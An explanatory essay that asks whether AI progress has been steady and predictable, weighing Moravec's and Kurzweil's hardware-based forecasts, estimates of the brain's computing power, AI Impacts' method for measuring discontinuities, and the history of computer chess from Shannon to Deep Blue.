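# Has AI progress been steady and predictable? Milestones, winters and sudden leaps

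## What steady, predictable and irregular progress would look like

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as play chess, read handwriting, translate, write and plan. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and still disagree about how it has progressed. In one account, machines mastered arithmetic, then printed text, then checkers, then chess as computers got faster, and anyone who knows how fast computers improve can roughly predict when machines will master the remaining skills. In the other, progress has been irregular, with decades in which little seemed to happen, collapses of funding, and leaps that few people saw coming.

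The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, held that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware to make a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. The AI executive Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sees a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings of public mood. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano also expect many modest steps, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky leaves more room for large insights whose timing nobody can predict. Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* attributes an older form of the irregular view to some AI practitioners,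 who thought that the hardware was already good enough and that unsolved conceptual problems were holding everything up. The essay rejects this view for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would have overwhelmed the computers of the time.

### Four separate claims

These people are not all arguing about the same thing. "AI progress is steady and predictable" bundles at least four claims:

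1. A metric, meaning some numerical measure of performance, rises smoothly over the years.
2. Faster computers drive the rise.
3. Machines master skills in an order that people could have foreseen.
4. People can forecast the dates in advance.

Any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Chess programs have improved smoothly, and not only because of better hardware, but the smoothness of the trend doesn't show how much hardware contributed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and her very noisy estimates are consistent with hardware supplying about half of that. For 2013 to 2021, the forum post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50% of the gain to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance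 of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, find a much larger role for hardware, with computing power explaining 88% of the variation in chess performance in their data from 1957 to 2019. Part of the difference may come from their method, because computers and programming technique improved over the same decades, so a regression on computing power can also pick up some of the effect of better programming.

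Progress driven by hardware can also be irregular. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the machines available to AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) for the whole period. He writes that the field "marked time" for those thirty years. The stall is therefore consistent with his view that hardware drives AI progress.

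Progress can follow a predictable order without predictable dates, as it did with the board game Go. Go is much harder for computers than chess, and machines did master it later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, a forecast that Thompson and colleagues quote as a failure. Hut was right that Go would come after chess, but the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, some eighty years sooner than he had suggested.

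How smooth progress is does not determine how predictable it is. Suppose a chess association tests programs on its own computers and replaces those computers every eight years. The ratings will jump with each replacement, and anyone who knows the schedule can predict when. An S-shaped curve is smooth throughout, but someone who has seen only its lower half cannot tell where it will flatten.

Even if progress follows a perfectly straight line, a forecaster can predict when AI will master a skill only if they know what score counts as mastery. In chess, that score is the world champion's rating. Moravec's map of human competence also includes "social interaction", for which nobody has a rating.

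### Milestones, metrics and the Elo scale

A milestone is a named achievement that someone has or has not reached, such as beating the world chess champion. A metric has a value every year, whether or not anything newsworthy happens. A trend is the line or curve that a forecaster fits to a metric's past values and extends forward. Much of the disagreement over whether progress is steady arises because some people look at milestones and others look at metrics, which can give very different impressions of progress, as they do in chess.

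Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings. Only the gap between two ratings means anything; adding 100 points to everybody would change no prediction. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If A leads B by 200 points, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.32. So E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76, which means A should score about 76 points in a hundred games. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* takes the same figure from the official table. If no games end in a draw, 0.76 is also A's chance of winning a single game. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that with a lead of 400 points, A is ten times as likely to win as B.

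Suppose a program gains exactly 50 rating points a year while the human champion stays at 2,800. Six years before the two ratings meet, the program is rated 2,500 and its expected score against the champion is 15% a game. Six years after they meet, it is 85%. The change is sharper in a match, because the stronger side's advantage accumulates over several games. Two years before the ratings meet, the program's expected score is 36% a game, but it would win a best-of-seven match without draws only about 22% of the time. Two years after, it would win about 78% of the time. The champion goes from clear favourite to clear underdog within four years, even though the program improves at the same rate as before.

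*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI develops, estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. But most people remember May 1997, when IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov.

AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* argues that if many narrow skills each cross the human range gradually and at different times, a general AI that combines them probably won't cross it much faster. It also says that general AI might differ from board games, for instance if better algorithms or more training data matter more to it than hardware does.

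### Measuring a jump in years

A sudden milestone is therefore poor evidence of a sudden advance. Identifying a sudden advance requires comparing the metric with its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a metric substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

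Suppose programs' ratings rise 50 points a year, then rise 250 in a single year. The programs have made five years of progress in one year, so they are four years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies the same method to a larger example. A metric had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, but now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

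Published figures for the size of a jump depend on whether the elapsed time is subtracted. AI Impacts describes a 2007 jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings as a bit over five years of progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* lists what appears to be the same jump as a four-year discontinuity in 2008, probably because it subtracts the year that elapsed. Some of the jump came from hardware rather than programming, since the association introduced faster test computers at about the same time as a strong new program took the lead.

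The project records only discontinuities of more than ten years, and it calls them "large" only if they are at least a hundred. By that standard, the Swedish ratings contain no discontinuities between 1984 and 2018. The ten-year threshold suits a survey that also covers ships, bridges and explosives over several centuries, but it is rather high for someone trying to date an event to within a few years, for whom a four-year surprise would already be a problem.

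Another problem with dividing by the past rate is that the same improvement counts as more years of progress the slower the metric has been moving, and as infinitely many if it has never moved. AI Impacts sensibly excludes such cases. Its example is a scooter brand that went from zero scooters in the world to one on its first day of production, which is more progress than in all previous history and is uninteresting. But the method is then of little use for an AI test on which every system so far has scored zero, because there is no past rate to divide by.

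### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Even with good data, whether progress looks smooth depends on what one plots. A chess program works by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. If ten moves are available at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Searching even slightly deeper therefore requires a much faster program. Grace cites an estimate that a program must run six times faster to search one level deeper.

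Doubling a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but raises its rating by a roughly fixed amount. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had assumed 200 per tenfold increase, or about 60 per doubling, and Grace also found 60 in what she calls forum folklore. AI Impacts gives a range of 30 to 60 per doubling.

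The table takes 60 points per doubling and a program that starts 600 points below the world champion.

| Doublings of speed | Positions examined, as a multiple of the start | Extra levels searched | Elo points gained | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.9 | 300 | 15% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 600 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 5.8 | 900 | 85% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7.7 | 1,200 | 97% |

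If speed doubles at regular intervals, each column accurately describes the same program's progress over time. The number of positions examined grows exponentially, while the Elo rating rises in a straight line. The score against the champion barely moves at first, then rises by 70 percentage points over ten doublings, then flattens again. A spectator who cared only about beating the champion would see a long stall followed by a breakthrough. According to Grace, progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other.

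The fixed gain per doubling is only a rule of thumb for the middle of the range. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) put DeepMind's program AlphaZero at around 3,500 Elo and calculated, from one estimate of perfect play, that it would already score about 36% against a perfect opponent. By the Elo formula, that leaves a gap of about 100 points, or two years at 50 points a year, so the post expected the curve to flatten within a few years. That forecast required an estimate of the ceiling from outside the data, not just the straight line. In a 2026 forum thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most*, Uri Blass claimed that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, compared with about 70 points in the past. Another contributor questioned this, and neither is strong evidence, but one would expect gains to diminish near a ceiling.

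Researchers can also choose which trend to assume, and their choice affects how many discontinuities they find. AI Impacts examined the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Assuming linear or exponential growth, it counted eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in one measure of size and six in another. It found none when it fitted the same data with a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

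The choice of metric can matter just as much. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear progress from them in the cost of a given amount of explosive energy, though it calls the evidence weak.

Whether progress was smooth is still a meaningful question, but anyone who says it was should name the scale and explain why they chose it. A forecaster has good reason to prefer a scale on which past progress was regular, which for chess is Elo. A professional player worried about losing to a machine should look at the expected score. A system's usefulness may follow a different curve again. Grace suggests that one more percentage point of accuracy in machine translation is worth much more at 90% than at 30%, so a program can seem to stagnate in test results during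 the years when people begin to rely on it.

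## Moravec's argument that skills fall to machines as computers get faster

Hans Moravec spent much of his career trying to make robots see with computers that could barely manage it, and in 1998 he turned that experience into a forecast. He never laid the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Human competence is a finite set of skills.
2. Each skill takes a certain amount of computing.
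3. The amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows steadily.
4. Machines have so far acquired skills in order of computing cost, cheapest first.

If all four are true, and machines keep to the same order, then machines should gain each remaining skill in roughly the year when an affordable computer becomes fast enough for it. But until a machine has a skill, it is hard to know how much computing that skill takes. Moravec tried to estimate this from robot vision and the human eye.

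### From a white line to a whole brain

Moravec began with what vision programs could do at each computer speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Speed | What a vision program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
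| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a space | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. A 10-MIPS computer executes 36 billion instructions in an hour, and a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute them in under four seconds. So the table shows the speeds at which a computer can perform each skill fast enough to be useful. A slower computer might still perform the skill, but would take longer.

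Moravec saw the same pattern in reading. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

Moravec's examples may be a biased sample. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They worked on problems where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knew. Progress in the first group of fields would naturally track computer speed, and is weak evidence about progress in the second. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then reasonably asked why anyone should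 expect programs to gain that knowledge at the same pace as hardware improves.

To get from vision programs to people, Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals about edges and motion in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. He knew from his own robots that a computer needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to

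100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reached the same figure by comparing weights. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up. He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

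In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within about a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He therefore estimated when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS, and predicted it would happen in the 2020s.

The date when computers match the brain's speed depends heavily on how fast they improve. AI programs in 1998 typically ran at up to 500 MIPS, so matching the brain required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computing per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Computers would reach the brain's speed around 2016 at one doubling a year, around 2024 at one every 18 months, and around 2033 at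 one every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore left some room for the pace to slow.

### The rising water

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, which the water began to cover around 1950. Theorem proving and chess are foothills, which it had reached by 1998. The peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century. Machines would then match the full range of human abilities around 2048, some twenty years after he expected the hardware to be affordable, so he didn't think the software would be ready as soon as the hardware was.

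The height of a skill on this map has little to do with how hard it feels. Most people find chess harder than walking across a room, but walking is higher on the map. Moravec explains this by evolution. Our ancestors had to find food and escape predators, so over hundreds of millions of years natural selection improved the parts of the brain that recognise things and move the body. They didn't need long division to survive, so selection didn't improve it. People are therefore extremely good at seeing and moving but very inefficient at arithmetic, and a computer needs far less power to match them at arithmetic than at seeing or moving.

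In 1998, anyone could see that machines had mastered arithmetic before chess. Moravec's map is a forecast because he also predicted that theorem proving would come well before hand-eye coordination, and gave a reason.

### Kurzweil's accelerating computers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized the argument, treating the accelerating growth of computing power as one case of a law that covers all technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The time this speed took to double fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001.

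Moravec argues that computers get faster because they help people design better ones. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the speed available, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dV/dt = abV, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = bNV, and the growth rate of V, abN, rises every year.

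The weak point is treating b as constant, which means that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. If good ideas get harder to find, growth slows. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology reaches its limits, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that a new technology had replaced the old one four times before, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Those four replacements give his argument some support, but they are weak evidence for a law.

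Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its wiring. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the estimate but kept the year.

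### How far the retina can stand in for the brain

Moravec's estimate assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 commentary, doubted this because the retina is a highly specialised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. Sandberg concluded from this that Moravec's figure was too low, apparently by mistake, since a smaller ratio gives a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. His separate count of signals in the cortex did give a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS.

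Moravec defended scaling by volume with the argument that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that the retina might do more computation for its volume than ordinary brain tissue, because vision matters so much, or less, because the retina has to be transparent.

Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough check of Moravec's estimate for the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than thirty experts. He measures computing in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions a second corresponds very roughly to 10^14 FLOP/s.

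Carlsmith found that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have trained neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust as they learn, to predict the signals that the retina's cells send. Extended to the whole retina, these networks would need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated. The scaling factor from retina to brain is also uncertain, ranging from 1,000 based on one count of neurons to a million based on synapses. Multiplying the retina estimates by these factors gives anywhere from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, depending on the figures used.

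Carlsmith gives the high end little weight, because reproducing every signal in the retina may take far more work than doing what the retina does. In his example, someone who didn't understand a computer chip and counted one operation per transistor per clock tick would overestimate its speed by a factor of 200,000. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He bases these estimates on other evidence, mainly about how neurons and synapses work.

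Moravec's figure is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, which is close for such a short calculation. Moravec conceded that the requirement would rise, "maybe a lot", if a computer had to imitate the brain in finer detail. He also cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which matched the world champion with a thirtieth of the computing power he had estimated for the brain. That supports his estimate only if the champion could apply just a thirtieth of his brain to chess, which nobody has measured.

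### What the hardware costs now

If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date moves by 3.3 doublings. That is about three years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and nearly seven if it doubles every two years. The argument can therefore hold despite large errors in the estimate, as long as computers keep improving quickly.

By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Graphics processors were first designed for drawing images, and AI researchers adopted them because they do many calculations at once. The V100 matched Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed, but at ten times his price of $1,000. Starting from the V100, the table shows when $1,000 would buy that much computing.

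| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Shortfall of $1,000 in 2020 | Date if the price halves every year | Date if it halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10 times | 2023 | 2027 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 100 times | 2027 | 2033 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10^16 | 2,000 times | 2031 | 2042 |

At the slowest pace Moravec recorded after the war, his 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,250 in 2026. Given inflation since 1998, that counts as a correct prediction. Kurzweil's date of 2023 looks clearly wrong, because the price would have had to fall 2,000-fold in three years.

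But the match is only in speed, and it uses the graphics processor's top speed. By Moravec's estimate, matching the brain also takes 100 terabytes of memory, and a V100 came with at most 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little. Carlsmith warns that memory is often the real obstacle. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

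Moravec's $1,000 price also turned out to be the wrong threshold. He assumed that a thinking machine had to cost less than the one person it replaced. Companies now run their largest AI systems in data centres and share each one among many users, so a system can pay for itself on hardware that no household could afford.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power by about 2010. Yudkowsky writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that this was nearly right, and gives the actual year as 2008. He objects to treating the hardware date as the date of human-level AI, which did not arrive in 2008 or 2010. Readers dispute whether Moravec meant it that way, and in 1998 he put the two dates far apart.

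### Whether a skill has a fixed price

Even Moravec's own examples count against the second premise, that each skill takes a certain amount of computing. He reports that in 1992 his laboratory cut the computing needed to build three-dimensional maps a hundredfold through better programming, which equals more than six doublings of computer speed. He puts road-following at 100 MIPS based on long Navlab trips, but he also writes that the Navlab vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995 used a 25-MIPS laptop. In chess, Grace found that hardware accounts for only about half the improvement.

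The computing power a skill requires therefore depends on the best program anyone has written for it. If programs for a skill keep improving, machines will reach it sooner than hardware alone suggests. A skill that nobody knows how to program has no known computing requirement yet, and no amount of speed will give it to machines. The brain estimate indicates roughly how much computing power would be enough if someone found the program, but not when that will happen.

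Learning also takes computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network for recognising images, which needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec foresaw a version of this, and expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them and then copy the results. This plan would work well for ResNet-152. A robot classifying ten pictures a second needs 10^11 FLOP/s, and a computer 1,000 times faster could complete the training in a little over a day. Nobody has an equivalent figure for everything a human brain learns, so we can't work out when computers could train a brain-sized program from when they could run one.

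### Whether the list of skills is finite

Moravec's flood can cover every human skill only if there is a limit to how much computing a skill can require. The estimate of the brain's computing power seems to provide that limit, since no skill that a single person performs can require more computing than that person's brain does. This limit is more useful than a complete list of skills, which nobody could write because new jobs and games keep appearing.

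Moravec's argument works less well for things that people achieve together. A mathematician proves a theorem using concepts that thousands of others developed over centuries, and a computer doesn't gain those concepts by matching the speed of one brain. Moravec recognised a similar problem with evolution, which he thought had needed up to 10^18 trials to produce human intelligence, counting each creature's life as one trial. He hoped engineers could succeed with far fewer, partly by looking at how animals had solved the same problems.

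The labels on the map are also too broad, because a single label can cover skills that machines acquire decades apart. "Theorem proving" was already falling to machines in 1998. Two years earlier, a program called EQP had run for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. But EQP worked within a narrow formal system, and programs that can tackle research problems across mathematics came only in the 2020s.

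### The predicted order against 2026

The programs that now write proofs are language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. They also write working software and can converse on almost any subject, while robots have advanced much less. Moravec's order has broadly held up, since machines became good at abstract work that people find difficult before they became good at housework.

Conversation fits Moravec's argument less neatly. He put social interaction among the highest peaks, alongside locomotion and hand-eye coordination, and didn't rank the three. If social interaction just means talking, machines got most of the way up one peak while still struggling on another. If it also includes reading faces, earning trust and knowing when to keep quiet, how far they have got is an open question. The forecast is not very precise, because whether it counts as right depends on what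 "social interaction" means.

Programming isn't on Moravec's map, but he expected people to still be doing it after robots had the minds of a lizard and then a mouse. He wrote that the next generation, with the mind of a monkey, would require thousands of programmers to build its simulations of the world. In fact, machines learned to write programs before robots had the all-round competence of his lizard.

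Moravec was also wrong about how machines would reach intelligence. In his replies to Hanson, he said that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by skimming the conscious surface of human thought. He wanted to build up from perception and movement, as evolution had. Language models instead learned largely from what people had written down, which is very close to that conscious surface. They did need enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge, as he had said real intelligence would. They plausibly came first because people had already written a vast amount of text, while nobody had recorded hand movements on anything like that scale. That would support Hanson's suspicion that some skills are held back more by a lack of knowledge than by slow computers.

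Moravec dated his robot forecasts, so they can be checked. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computing power to increase a thousandfold within a decade and make reptile-like robots possible. The computers that controlled research robots improved almost on schedule, from about 1 MIPS in 1990 to nearly 1,000 by 1999, but the reptile-like robots did not arrive on time. In 1999 he predicted that they would need 5,000 MIPS and appear around 2010, by which time he thought human-sized robots might do almost any simple chore. He correctly expected small robot vacuum cleaners that would fit under furniture and return to a dock to recharge. But in 2026 a robot that can do almost any chore in an ordinary home is still not a routine product, even though the V100 of 2020 had, by his measure, 20,000 times the speed he thought a reptile-like robot needed.

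Reliability may be part of the explanation. Moravec noted that customers wanted robots to run for six months without trouble, and rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. The 1995 Navlab vehicle drove itself more than 95% of the way from Washington to San Diego, but it still needed a driver on board to handle the rest.

Moravec said he would be proved wrong if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain and some animal or human skill still eluded robots. That would mean brains have something computers lack. Household dexterity now comes close to being such a skill. It doesn't yet prove him wrong, because his brain estimate may be too low, robots lack the memory, and the right training data may not exist yet. But slow computers are a weaker explanation for the delay than they were in 1998.

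### Necessary but not sufficient

The hardware argument is easiest to defend in a more modest form. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software as the more controversial part. He hoped to get it by scanning the brain and copying its design. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch made a similar point against Moravec, arguing that a proper structure is necessary as well as speed. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, but he estimated that the computers of early AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

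If that is right, AI researchers could not have produced human-level vision or conversation on the 1-MIPS computers they used for decades, however clever their ideas. Dettmers (2015) gives an example from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He writes that sound ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the computers of the time, and that progress came quickly once researchers could run them on graphics processors. In cases like this, nobody could have predicted from the ideas alone when they would start to work.

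Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998, and when Hanson pressed him, he illustrated the claim with a small model. A thousand researchers each have an ordinary 100-MIPS computer, and computing per dollar doubles every year, so they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If their funders dismiss half of them and double the computing for the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, it is ready in year 14, but they succeed then only if they can discover in 14 years what a thousand would have discovered in 20. Moravec didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error, so even in his own model, faster computers bring success sooner only if there are enough researchers to work out how to use them.

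## Chess: a steady curve and badly dated forecasts

Claims about steady progress are easiest to check in chess, because programs and people share a rating scale and several well-informed people made dated forecasts. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in 1949 how a computer could play the game. He thought the problem had no practical importance, but AI Impacts quotes his hope that it would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". In 1951 Alan Turing published the first program for a full game, which he had worked out on paper. The first complete program to run on a computer appeared around 1957 and played like a beginner, with an estimated rating of 800.

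In November of that year Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet address prepared with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show how little evidence they had. One program played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several others could play chess at a rudimentary level, and research seemed to be moving fast. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

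### How a program chooses a move

Most chess programs still follow Shannon's basic plan of looking ahead to some depth and scoring the final position of each line. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists typical values: if a pawn counts as 100, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The program adjusts the total for factors such as how freely the pieces can move and how well the pawns shelter the king.

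The score alone is a poor guide, since a player can be a queen ahead and one move from being checkmated. The program corrects for this by looking ahead. It assumes each side will choose its best move, and works backwards from the final positions to find the move that leads to the best result it can force.

A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with depth, but a method called alpha-beta search lets the program safely ignore most of them. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3. It then examines a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies would hold the score to 2. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because they can't make that move any better. In the ideal case, this cuts the effective number of choices at each level to its square root, from about 35 to about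 6, which is why each extra level requires a sixfold increase in speed.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Trying to Make Computers More Like Humans* described the best chess machine of 1990, Deep Thought, as examining over 150 million positions for a move, at a million a second. That many positions can cover about five levels if there are 35 choices at each level, or ten levels if there are six choices. Ten levels matches the newspaper's report that the machine looked more than five moves ahead for each player.

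Later programmers accepted some risk of error so that their programs could search deeper. These programs search the most promising moves fully and the rest less deeply. They also stop searching a position if it is so good that the opponent could move twice in a row without rescuing it. Regan reports that such tricks bring the effective number of choices below two. At exactly two choices, a search of 150 million positions would reach 27 levels, although it would be less thorough in places.

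Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured how search depth affected playing strength by playing versions of his chess machine Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Grace reports a gain of about 200 Elo points per extra level of depth between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and smaller gains above that. If each extra level requires six times the speed, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of speed.

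### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

In August 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet* that Levy offered to bet £500 that this would not happen, and that their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. He won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*).

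Many of the strongest machines of the next two decades had circuits designed for chess, including Belle. In the early 1980s, Belle and its rival Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, became the first machines to earn ratings above 2,200, the usual mark of a master. In 1988 HiTech, which Hans Berliner built at Carnegie Mellon University, passed 2,400. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, working separately at the same university, built Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. It earned a rating of 2,552. In 1989 it beat Levy in all four games but lost both games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

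According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, IBM was drawn to computer chess by the recognition that beating the world champion would bring, and it developed Deep Blue. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. He said afterwards that he had sometimes seen deep intelligence in the machine's moves, and suggested that human players had intervened in the second game.

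By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's results improved by about 180 points between the two matches. But each match had only six games, so a little luck could account for much of the gain. Regan gets more information from the same games by comparing the moves with the analysis of a strong later program, Rybka 3, and estimating the rating that matches that standard of play. His 95% confidence intervals are still wide.

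| Year | Machine | Opponent | Result for the machine | Machine's rating, judged by its moves | Opponent's rating, judged the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Levy | Lost | 2,120 ± 490 | 2,280 ± 415 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Kasparov | Lost 0–2 | 2,265 ± 815 | 2,445 ± 340 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Lost 2–4 | 2,915 ± 200 | 2,610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Won 3½–2½ | 2,850 ± 190 | 2,585 ± 260 |
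| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | Drew 4–4 | 3,055 ± 140 | 2,885 ± 155 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | Drew 3–3 | 2,855 ± 275 | 2,750 ± 305 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | Won 4–2 | 2,985 ± 160 | 2,740 ± 265 |

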